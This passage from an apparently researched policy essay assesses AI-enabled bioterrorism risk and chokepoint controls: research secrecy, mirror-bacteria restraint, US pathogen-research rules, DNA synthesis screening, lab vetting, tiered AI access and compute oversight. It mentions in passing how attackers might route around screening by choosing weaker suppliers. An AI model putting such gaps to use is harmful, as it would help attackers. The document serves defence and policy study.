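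Parry and colleagues also count accidents, and on that definition the historical count may not be zero. Ord describes credible investigations as about evenly split on whether Covid-19, which killed more than 25 million people, escaped from a laboratory. The tournament's rule was to count an event with a 50 per cent chance of laboratory origin as half an event. Half an event in 81 years is about 0.6 per cent a year, twice the panel's first median. Many virologists also think the 1977 influenza epidemic came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and including it could push the rate above 1 per cent. So if accidents count, the panel's median may be too low, unless most of its members thought Covid-19 was unlikely to have come from a laboratory. But a leak from a research institute is not evidence that a lone attacker could succeed.

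Righetti recalls a 2005 survey, named after the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. No such attack killed large numbers of people in that period. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, however, so whether the experts were right depends on whether those bombs count as chemical attacks.

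Who speaks publicly about the risk may also bias how it is perceived. Second Thoughts suggests that advocacy and policy organisations do much of the public talking about biological weapons and have reason to dwell on the worst cases, which makes the danger sound closer than it seems to people who work in laboratories. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the continuing disagreement among well-informed people to the lack of any real AI-enabled attack to learn from.

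### Whose baseline?

A baseline, strictly speaking, is the risk if no new preventive measures are taken. Hardly any of the published figures estimate this, even when they are called baselines.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate | Assumption about prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, in Wiblin and colleagues | Existential catastrophe from any cause | A century from 2020 | 1 in 6, or 1 in 3 on "business as usual" | People respond to the danger, or mostly go on ignoring it |
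| Forecasting Research Institute | Death of a tenth of humanity from any cause | 2022 to 2100 | 20% (experts), 9% (superforecasters) | Whatever each forecaster expected |
| Williams | Extinction from pathogens | 2022 to 2100 | 1.01% (experts), 0.012% (superforecasters) | Whatever each forecaster expected |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with stronger AI | Whatever each forecaster expected |
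| Parry and colleagues | The same, or $1 trillion of damage | 2028 | 0.3%, then 0.2% | Whatever each forecaster expected |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group | One year | 0.15%, or about 1% with stronger AI | No further safeguards |

A forecaster who expects strict new laws will give a lower estimate of the risk than one who expects none, even if they agree on how dangerous the technology is. Subtracting the benefit of those laws from the lower estimate would count it twice. The opposite mistake is to treat Righetti's 1 per cent as a prediction. He was estimating what would happen if AI became that helpful and nobody did anything about it, but AI companies have already put some safeguards in place.

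The 0.15 per cent is the only figure in the table that isolates the risk from lone attackers, the main target of mass surveillance. The others also include some combination of laboratory accidents, state weapons programmes, nuclear war and AI beyond human control. Neither Ord's one in six nor even the 0.3 per cent is therefore a measure of the risk that mass surveillance could remove.

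## Can dangerous discoveries be prevented or kept secret?

If nobody knows how to make a weapon, the number of people who would like to use one matters much less. Withholding knowledge is also one of the least intrusive kinds of prevention, since it restricts only a few researchers. Scientists and governments have tried it many times, with mixed results.

### Szilard's dilemma

In Bostrom's story of the easy atomic bomb, Leo Szilard tries to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. If he is vague about why, he is asking them to give up the credit for a discovery, and perhaps a career, for a reason they cannot check. A full explanation is more persuasive, but everyone who hears it might pass on the secret. Bostrom concludes that Szilard is likely to fail either way.

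The dilemma is worst when explaining why a discovery should be kept secret also reveals how to make the weapon. Anyone who learned that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass could destroy a city would need to know very little more to build such a weapon. A warning is much less useful to an attacker if the weapon takes years of skilled work even for people who know that it is possible.

A government that banned the research would struggle to keep the discovery secret. Displaced physicists would work out what it was hiding, and foreign scientists would find it anyway. The government could not defend the ban in court or in public without disclosing the reason for it. An opponent of the ban might publish the secret on principle, and careless employees and spies would leak more.

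Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes a further problem called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing some result would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory able to publish it means well but has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging this. If *n* laboratories decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5 per cent for five laboratories, 63 per cent for a hundred and over 99 per cent for 500. Laboratories can correct each other's mistakes by conferring first, but this gets harder as their number grows.

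Bostrom therefore calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure". A stopgap can still reduce the risk substantially if a defence is on its way. Suppose that a weapon carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe once it is discovered, and that a reliable defence will arrive in 30 years regardless of when that discovery happens. If the discovery comes in ten years, the world is exposed for 20 years, and the total risk is about 18 per cent. If secrecy delays the discovery by 15 years, the exposure lasts only five years and the risk falls to about 5 per cent. If no defence ever arrives, the delay only postpones the danger.

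### What the physicists did

The real Szilard also tried to stop his colleagues from publishing. By early 1939 German chemists had announced that uranium nuclei can split, but physicists did not yet know whether a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others and sustain a chain reaction. Szilard, then in New York, feared a German bomb, and in February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest keeping any such result private. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed to wait.

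But Joliot's group published evidence of the neutrons in *Nature* in March. The Americans then saw no point in withholding their own results and published them in mid-April. A week later, Joliot's group published an estimate of the number of neutrons. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

A second attempt in 1940 worked much better. With Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which decided whether to hold them back. The committee had no legal power, but authors and editors complied. Chemists in California identified plutonium in early 1941, but their papers did not appear until 1946.

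In one case, secrecy may have slowed the development of a dangerous technology. Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and they kept the measurement secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe concluded in 1941 that graphite would not work, probably because his was impure, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the Germans, who also had far less money and fewer staff than the Americans.

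But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Spies helped, but according to the account Bostrom cites, the Soviets would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

Breit had unusually good conditions for keeping research secret. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of the scientists feared the same enemy. They also already knew about fission, so asking them to keep quiet revealed little they could not have worked out. Even so, as Sandberg points out, governments failed to keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret. They did better at restricting materials and key components.

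### The agreement not to make mirror bacteria

The 38 scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in December 2024 published their reasons rather than keeping them secret. This gave little help to anyone wanting to make such bacteria, because a reader convinced that they would be dangerous is still far from being able to make them.

The group made a narrow request, set out in slides from a National Academies meeting as a starting point for discussion. It proposed that, given current understanding, nobody should create mirror bacteria. Scientists should study the risks openly without bringing their creation any closer, and consider controls on the technologies that lead towards them. Work on synthetic cells and on mirror-image molecules for medicines should continue. The group thought living mirror cells had limited benefits compared with the molecules, so most researchers would lose little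 by agreeing.

Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they do not believe anyone is still actively pursuing mirror bacteria. However, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a living mirror cell. The RAND team thinks scientists might go ahead because they reject the warning, believe they could control the organism or want it as a weapon.

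This restraint is almost entirely voluntary. The warning was a published article, and scientists who did not sign it have promised nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger action by governments. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against the research, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The United States has only stopped funding it.

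Hardly anyone openly defends making a mirror-image organism. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, says nearly everyone considers it "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists disagree about how many of the earlier steps to allow. In September 2025 Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, published a commentary in *Nature* asking whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. It appeared just before meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies on where to draw red lines, according to the blog post *Mirror Life* (2025). Somebody could quickly cross a line drawn just short of a living cell, but a much earlier line will block useful medical research and may lose the support that makes the agreement work.

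Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy about mirror life "infeasible and destabilizing", since the materials and skills exist in many countries and secret work would invite suspicion. They want the United States to commit clearly to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and to work with China toward mutual restraint. They also think there would be few reliable early signs of success, and that the first working organism might already be impossible to contain.

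The agreement has not yet been tested, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in the past two years anyway. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to make one in ten to 30 years. Restraint will be harder to maintain when the work is cheaper and a laboratory could finish it within one grant.

### American policy on pathogen research

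Biologists have stopped work voluntarily before. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. They did so until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. It probably helped that the pause was short and that most of the work could then resume. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for such research soon afterwards, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with rules for all biological hazards.

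Holding back finished results has proved harder, because many people already know them by the time a journal has to decide whether to publish. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread between mammals. One team had already presented its work at a conference. The board reversed its advice a few months later, after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012.

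A funder can act before anyone does the experiment. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous pathogen research and to write a new policy, which they completed in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, making it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms.

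If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who find that their work may have produced such an outcome must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. They can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise or report it.

The policy covers research the government funds. Institutions that take federal money must also report similar work they do with other funds, but according to another footnote, stopping all such work would require a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that the only federal biosafety rules with enforceable legal penalties are those for a list of particular agents and toxins. A bill by Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters would set up an independent board, but the Washington Examiner's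 *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* describes its purpose as taking the final decision on grants away from the NIH, which would still leave out privately funded research.

Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, which is a reason for the exemption. But designs are much easier to copy than organisms, so the exemption does little to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading.

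Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, told Huxiu's source that the policy's wording leaves so much uncertain that it could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Forty projects that agencies halted in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

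The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Agencies have until mid-January to write their detailed guidance, so it is too early to say how strictly they will apply the policy.

Past bans give some idea of how well future ones might work. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders and individual states kept the field going. Sandberg reviews this and many other attempts to restrain technology. He finds that none of the bans he examined was completely effective, but that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Governments agreed to ban weather warfare in 1977 and blinding lasers in 1995, and armies seem to have had little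 interest in either. American export controls in the 1990s could not contain encryption software, which anyone could copy.

He also finds that researchers are easier to stop than criminals. Drug prohibition has drastically reduced scientific work on the banned substances, while illegal producers have kept inventing new drugs. Strict rules on pathogens could likewise do more to hold back the people who study them than the few who would misuse them.

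### Why good and harmful knowledge are hard to separate

Pathogen research is difficult to ban largely because so much of it is useful. Nielsen thinks the same is true of any sufficiently deep understanding. Understanding a system means knowing which changes produce which effects, and someone who knows how to make an effect smaller usually knows something about making it larger. For example, doctors who use a modified virus to deliver gene therapy have to control patients' immune responses and how often the treatment does serious harm. They cannot learn to do this without also learning what would make the outcome worse.

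In a passage that Nielsen (2024) quotes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, von Neumann drew the gloomier conclusion that the more useful such techniques were, the more destabilising they could also be. If so, people would lose the most by giving up the knowledge they most want to control.

This argument is most convincing for general principles. Benefits and harms are easier to separate when the work is closer to a particular product. For example, mirror-image drugs can be made without creating living mirror bacteria. Similarly, Bostrom argues that physicists should not work on laser enrichment of uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for easier access to bombs. In both cases, people could give up the dangerous project and keep most of the benefits, which they could not do if they gave up virology or nuclear physics.

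The Arc Institute attempted this kind of separation with its biological model Evo 2. It left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model then performed very poorly on human viruses. Nielsen does not consider this a serious approach to safety, because companies developing gene therapies have a strong commercial reason to want models that perform well on such viruses.

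### Is discovery inevitable?

If someone were bound to make every possible discovery eventually, restraint could only delay the dangerous ones. In 2009 Bostrom proposed something close to that premise, the technology completion conjecture. It states that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg mentions some ideas that were not built for a long time. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by rotating screw centuries before the helicopter, and by 1991 engineers had built most of a calculating machine that Charles Babbage had conceived in the 1820s.

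The conjecture seems to contradict Nielsen, who thinks that people will never invent most possible technologies and that institutions affect which ones they do invent. Simple counting supports him. If a device has 20 parts and each could be any of 1,000 kinds, there are 10<sup>60</sup> possible devices. Testing a billion of them every second for a billion years would cover only about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

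Sandberg accepts the arithmetic but thinks it misses the point, because the conjecture is about capabilities, and many different devices can provide the same capability. People learned to fly without examining every possible flying machine. Likewise, if enough designs would let one person kill millions, people may find one while leaving nearly all the others unexplored. The two views are compatible, since humanity may well never find a particular destructive recipe but could still find another if there are many. The main disagreement is over how common such recipes are and how close they are to things people want for other reasons, and neither writer has a way to measure that.

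Nuclear history suggests that how soon a discovery is made depends greatly on how close it is to existing research. Once chemists had announced fission, the next question was obvious to every specialist, and groups in Paris and New York answered it within weeks of each other. If either group had not existed, the answer would have come only slightly later. Discoveries further from the main lines of research can take much longer. For example, researchers looking for a drug are unlikely to build a whole mirror bacterium by accident.

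Even if a discovery is inevitable, its date can matter, as the example of the 30-year wait for a defence showed. That is a reason to slow particular lines of research, but not to give up new technology in general, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and disastrous. It would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Sandberg is pessimistic even about selective bans, at least in the long run. He expects that if cheap and deadly technologies are possible, somebody will eventually develop them even if they are banned.

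### Mapping the tech tree

People can avoid a dangerous line of research only if they recognise it in time. They rarely know what a technology will do while it is still easy to stop, and by the time they know, many of them depend on it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that researchers should "look into the urn, identify black balls" and leave them there.

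Researchers could try to foresee dangerous discoveries by working out which technologies depend on which, then marking the branches that lead to danger. For existing fields, they could combine patent analysis, expert surveys and computer simulations into a ranking that allows for uncertainty, much as some aerospace planners already do. For technologies that nobody can build yet, they would have to ask what known physics permits and what engineers could plausibly build.

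Ćirković compares Bostrom's pessimism about relinquishment to giving up on a broken car because it has tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic needs only a rough idea of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. But the comparison makes Ćirković's proposal look more workable than it is, because mechanics learn from thousands of broken cars and nobody has seen a technological civilisation fail.

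One objection to mapping possible technologies is that there are far too many. Ćirković replies that people have often been wrong to call things impossible, as Auguste Comte was when he insisted that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. He thinks the burden of proof is on the sceptic. But a map of technologies that do not exist yet would probably have large gaps, because experts have failed to recognise even a military technology already described on paper. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no value in it. American engineers translated it and used it in developing the stealth bomber, Sandberg writes.

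An accurate map might be worse, because it would be a guide to the most destructive things people could make, and a thief would have to steal it only once. Even a vague version would save an attacker a lot of work. If only one promising idea in 10,000 works, an attacker with the map can start with that idea instead of trying about 5,000 others first, on average.

The mapmakers would also face Szilard's dilemma, since they could not easily persuade governments to close off a line of research without showing where it leads. Nielsen describes the same difficulty in arguments about superintelligent AI and calls it one of three "persuasion paradoxes". The most direct way to convince people that a catastrophe is possible is to describe in detail how it would happen, but most people who could do so are sensibly reluctant.

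Some of this is avoidable. A map could mark whole areas of research as dangerous without giving any recipes, and its makers could show the details to only a few reviewers. The mirror-life warning was in effect one entry on such a map, and publishing it seems to have been wise because it reached scientists long before anybody could misuse the technology. Early warnings are the safest to publish but also the most likely to be wrong. Mapmakers would know much more about a technology that is nearly ready, but they could safely publish much less about it.

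### Which discoveries can people withhold?

Restraint is most likely to work when a discovery is expensive, only a few groups could make it, and it would bring little benefit. High costs make a project slow and hard to hide. When only a few groups are involved, they can talk to one another, and it is less likely that one of them will misjudge the danger. If the benefits are small, nobody gives up much by abstaining or gains much by cheating.

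Mirror bacteria currently meet all three conditions. Laser enrichment is costly and few groups could develop it, but the companies working on it expect to make money, which is probably why the work continues despite the obvious danger. Most research on viruses meets none of the conditions, since a great many laboratories can do it and much of it may save lives. A general ban on it would do harm and wouldn't stop all of the work, so governments can reasonably do no more than refuse to allow a few experiments.

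Whether a dangerous discovery can be prevented depends on how hard it is to make, which can be very different from how hard it is to use. A weapon that anyone could make at home might still have taken a large laboratory 20 years to discover, and in that case a few scientists could have prevented it by never starting the research. Once one group has succeeded and the method has leaked, the difficulty of the original research no longer protects anyone. AI weakens this protection even before the discovery is made, because it makes research cheaper and more groups can afford to try.

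## How far can checks at a few points go?

Someone who knows how to make a weapon still has to obtain what it requires. If that includes a material, machine or service that only a few suppliers control, a government can watch those suppliers and leave nearly everyone else alone. Security specialists call such a bottleneck a chokepoint. Checks there can work even against an unknown attacker who has told no one about their plans, because that person still has to order from one of the suppliers.

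An attack needs all of its ingredients, so a strong check on one can make up for a weak check on another. In the earlier imaginary example, the attacker's chance of success rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 once AI supplied the information. If controls then cut the chance of obtaining the materials from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the attacker's chance of success would fall to 1 in 2,000, which is lower than before AI helped.

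### The nuclear precedent

Governments have used such checks longest on plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements, seal containers, film storage areas and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. They cover roughly 1,300 sites, and hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry meets them.

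The results have been better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine countries have them today, and Bostrom gives part of the credit to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. It is hard to say how much these efforts helped, since many governments also had allies to protect them or did not want the expense. Police have recovered stolen weapons-usable material about 20 times since the early 1990s, nearly always in amounts far too small for a bomb.

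The failures have involved governments. Iraq had signed the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that lets it visit places a country has not declared, though each country can choose whether to sign. When North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, inspectors could only report it.

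Fissile material is unusually easy to control because making it takes a large plant, very few people have a legitimate use for it, and a thief cannot grow more from a stolen sample. Living things are harder to control because they multiply and tens of thousands of laboratories have good reasons to work with them. Biological controls therefore concentrate on particular services that laboratories buy.

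### DNA orders

Researchers seldom make long stretches of DNA themselves. They send a sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it to them. Before filling the order, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is a real scientist with a plausible reason for wanting it. These checks, known as synthesis screening, matter because a person could otherwise obtain the genetic material of a dangerous virus without access to a sample.

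The screening of DNA orders began as a response to alarm when scientists announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the middle of the decade, private firms had developed screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Many of the largest companies used it. In April 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that met certain requirements (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A year later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules.

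The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the requirements. Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance, but NIST will now test them with mock attacks. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

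The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. Bostrom would prefer that nobody could buy these machines and that a few closely monitored companies made DNA for everybody. The new policy lets laboratories keep them but requires each machine to run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, so DNA made in the customer's laboratory is still subject to screening.

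Screening DNA orders intrudes on very few people. Someone who never orders DNA has no contact with it, and most scientists who do will notice only some extra paperwork. The main drawback is that an order may reveal a company's unpublished research, though encrypted screening could reduce that problem.

But the American rules depend on federal money and do not bind privately funded buyers. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks, and that careful companies have had to compete with careless ones. This helps explain why the industry has asked for regulation. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). However,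 companies that help write their own rules may shape them to suit themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists such "regulatory capture" among the risks.

Congress is considering several bills on screening synthetic DNA. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, which would make screening compulsory for every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers and would add audits and adversarial tests. NTI hopes Congress will merge the rival bills and pass the combined bill early in 2027.

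*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out screening targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If four suppliers in five screened and each caught nine dangerous orders in ten, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier would have a 72 per cent chance of being stopped. The chance would be much lower if the buyer knew which suppliers to avoid. Monrad and colleagues therefore add a target of "strategic ambiguity", meaning that nothing a government or company publishes should make the weaker suppliers easy to identify. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

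No one has measured how many attacks screening has prevented, and so few attempts are on record that measuring this may be impossible. The best available substitute is the judgement of the forecasters who thought screening laws and closed AI models together would remove most of the risk AI had added.

### Laboratories and the people in them

Laboratory checks cover people who already have the skills and equipment. In the United States, any organisation that holds one of the listed dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, whoever funds its research. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, looking among other things for serious criminal convictions and links to terrorism. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to keep assessing whether their staff are reliable, so managers and colleagues watch for worrying behaviour. This is much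 more intrusive than checking a DNA order, but it affects only thousands of people, who all chose the work.

The government adopted the stricter rules after the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at an army laboratory who was authorised to handle anthrax. He killed himself before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the only fatal bioterrorist attack in decades was carried out by one of the people whom vetting is meant to screen. Background checks examine a person's past, so they can miss someone who changes after passing.

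Vetting may still be most useful in the first few years after a dangerous discovery. Bostrom expects some destructive technologies to be so difficult at first that only specialists in one type of laboratory could use them. Screening applicants for those few posts could noticeably reduce the risk while other protections were being built, but it would do less once the method became easy.

American policy now spreads responsibility well beyond the laboratories on the list. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said the July 2026 rules require "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise" to assess and monitor risks.

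Hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories are harder for checks to reach. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the number of them handling dangerous material with little or no standard oversight. Most mean no harm, but they could have accidents, and unauthorised people might get hold of what they keep. Bostrom suggests licences to discourage amateur biology. GovAI puts more weight on better safety systems, which seems the more promising place to start, because well-meaning amateurs have reason to accept help with safety but may hide from a licensing office.

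### Who may use the strongest AI models

AI developers can control who uses a model, much as a laboratory controls who enters. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it described them as the same underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and computer security. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

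Filters hinder vaccine developers as well as attackers, and tiered access of this kind eases that problem. The public version can be strict if serious researchers can use a less restricted one. To get access, those researchers must say who they are and what they are working on. Small laboratories and those in poorer countries may find it harder to prove that they deserve it.

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) gives an example of a capability that Anthropic restricts. In August the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in finding new drugs, but said that protein design was not generally available in its most capable model. Steph Guerra of RAND told Owens that access to scientific data should be tiered too, so that legitimate scientists could obtain the data most open to misuse but the public could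 not. Biologists have usually published such data freely, and restricting it would slow some research.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the structural biologist Kaelber (2026) doubts that controls on chatbots will do as much against biological threats as against cyberattacks, because other, more specialised AI tools do the crucial design work. He writes that perhaps one designed protein in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025, so a small team can now do what once took far more labour. He still thinks that nobody can manufacture a virus without the biological supply chain. If he is right, checks on materials matter more than checks on chatbots.

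### Watching what AI users ask

Companies can also monitor what people do after a tier system has given them access. AI companies run automated filters over conversations, and staff may review the ones that look dangerous, ban the account or tell the police. Under terms Anthropic introduced in 2025, it can keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. The five cases involving biological research that it disclosed came from this kind of monitoring. According to Kaelber, the users in those cases had hidden their countries, so the company could not have relied on what they told it about themselves.

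Monitoring AI companies' customers affects far more people than the other checks do. There are only a few leading AI companies, just as there are few large DNA suppliers, but ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025. People also tell chatbots about their health, marriages and work. Checks at a chokepoint spare the public only if most people have little reason to pass through it. Monitoring these customers is therefore already a form of mass monitoring, although a private firm does it and people can choose not to use the product.

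The hardest decision is when to call the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia whose conversations described gun violence. Staff considered alerting the police but saw no sign of an imminent, credible plan. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then broadened its criteria for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under the new ones. Broader criteria will catch more real plans, but they will also send police to novelists and people who were only venting. Someone planning to spread a disease may ask only technical questions that don't sound violent, so the company has to guess at their intent.

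### Oversight of computing power

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest details. A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI can watch chip sales and large data centres without reading anybody's conversations. It collects only how many chips a company has, where they are and roughly how much computation a training run used, so this is the least intrusive of the checks for ordinary people.

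*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes the most forceful use of this lever. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. As a first step, they propose an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it if governments decide to. They argue that even people who don't worry about AI escaping control should want one, because it would also help against terrorism.

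They also acknowledge that the dependence on huge numbers of chips could end. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could be matched with 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years. A fixed legal threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Running a finished model also takes far less equipment than training it, so once a developer has released one for download, watching data centres reveals little about who is using it.

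The law on all these checks is uneven. The table gives the main rules and proposals.

| Check | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Compulsory for federally funded life science, in full from October 2027 | Voluntary guidance, issued in 2024 | The Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 |
| Laboratories with dangerous pathogens | Registration, and FBI checks on staff | Laboratories must notify the Home Office; ministers can bar individuals | Safety rules for workers and modified microbes; vetting of staff left to member states |
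| Access to AI models | No federal statute requires tiers; California makes large developers publish safety plans | No specific statute | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks |
| Reports about AI users | Companies may tell police about an emergency | Withholding information about planned terrorism is a crime | Online hosts must report suspected threats to life; how far this covers chatbots is unclear |
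| Computing power | Export controls on advanced chips; California's rules start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No specific statute | Developers must notify the Commission at 10<sup>25</sup> operations |

### Nine layers of defence

In August 2026 RAND published an analysis, led by Guerra, of how to combine such checks. It proposes nine measures with four aims, which Owens lists as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring people from trying. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the study covers only events about ten times the scale of Covid-19 or worse. If scale is measured by deaths, that would mean at least 250 million, about a fifth of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

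One argument for layered checks is that several weak barriers can together stop most attempts. If an attacker had to get past nine independent barriers and each stopped only 30 per cent of attempts, 4 per cent would get past them all. But real barriers are not independent. A government with its own laboratories, DNA machines and AI models could avoid most of them at once.

RAND's team therefore divided attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group up to a state whose science nearly matches America's. A lone person with little training depends on outside suppliers, and controls on information and materials may be enough to stop them. These controls mostly cannot stop states, but states have territory, leaders and populations to lose, so other governments can deter them. RAND counts preparation for epidemics as part of deterrence, since a weapon is less tempting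 if the target can cope with it.

ScholarPeer reports that well-funded groups are hard to block and that ideologically driven ones are hard to deter. Neither method would therefore work well against a rich group with an extreme ideology. Aum Shinrikyo's own incompetence stopped its biological programme. Against a more capable successor, the useful layers of defence would probably be those that detect preparations, because a large organisation has to recruit people, rent buildings and keep its members quiet.

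To improve detection, RAND suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs. An odd DNA order or an odd conversation with an AI means little alone, but the two together might justify a visit. However, an agency that combines everyone's records can also build up a picture of a person's life, which a DNA company can't do by checking its own orders. The proposal would need strict limits on what gets shared to remain a set of checks at a few points.

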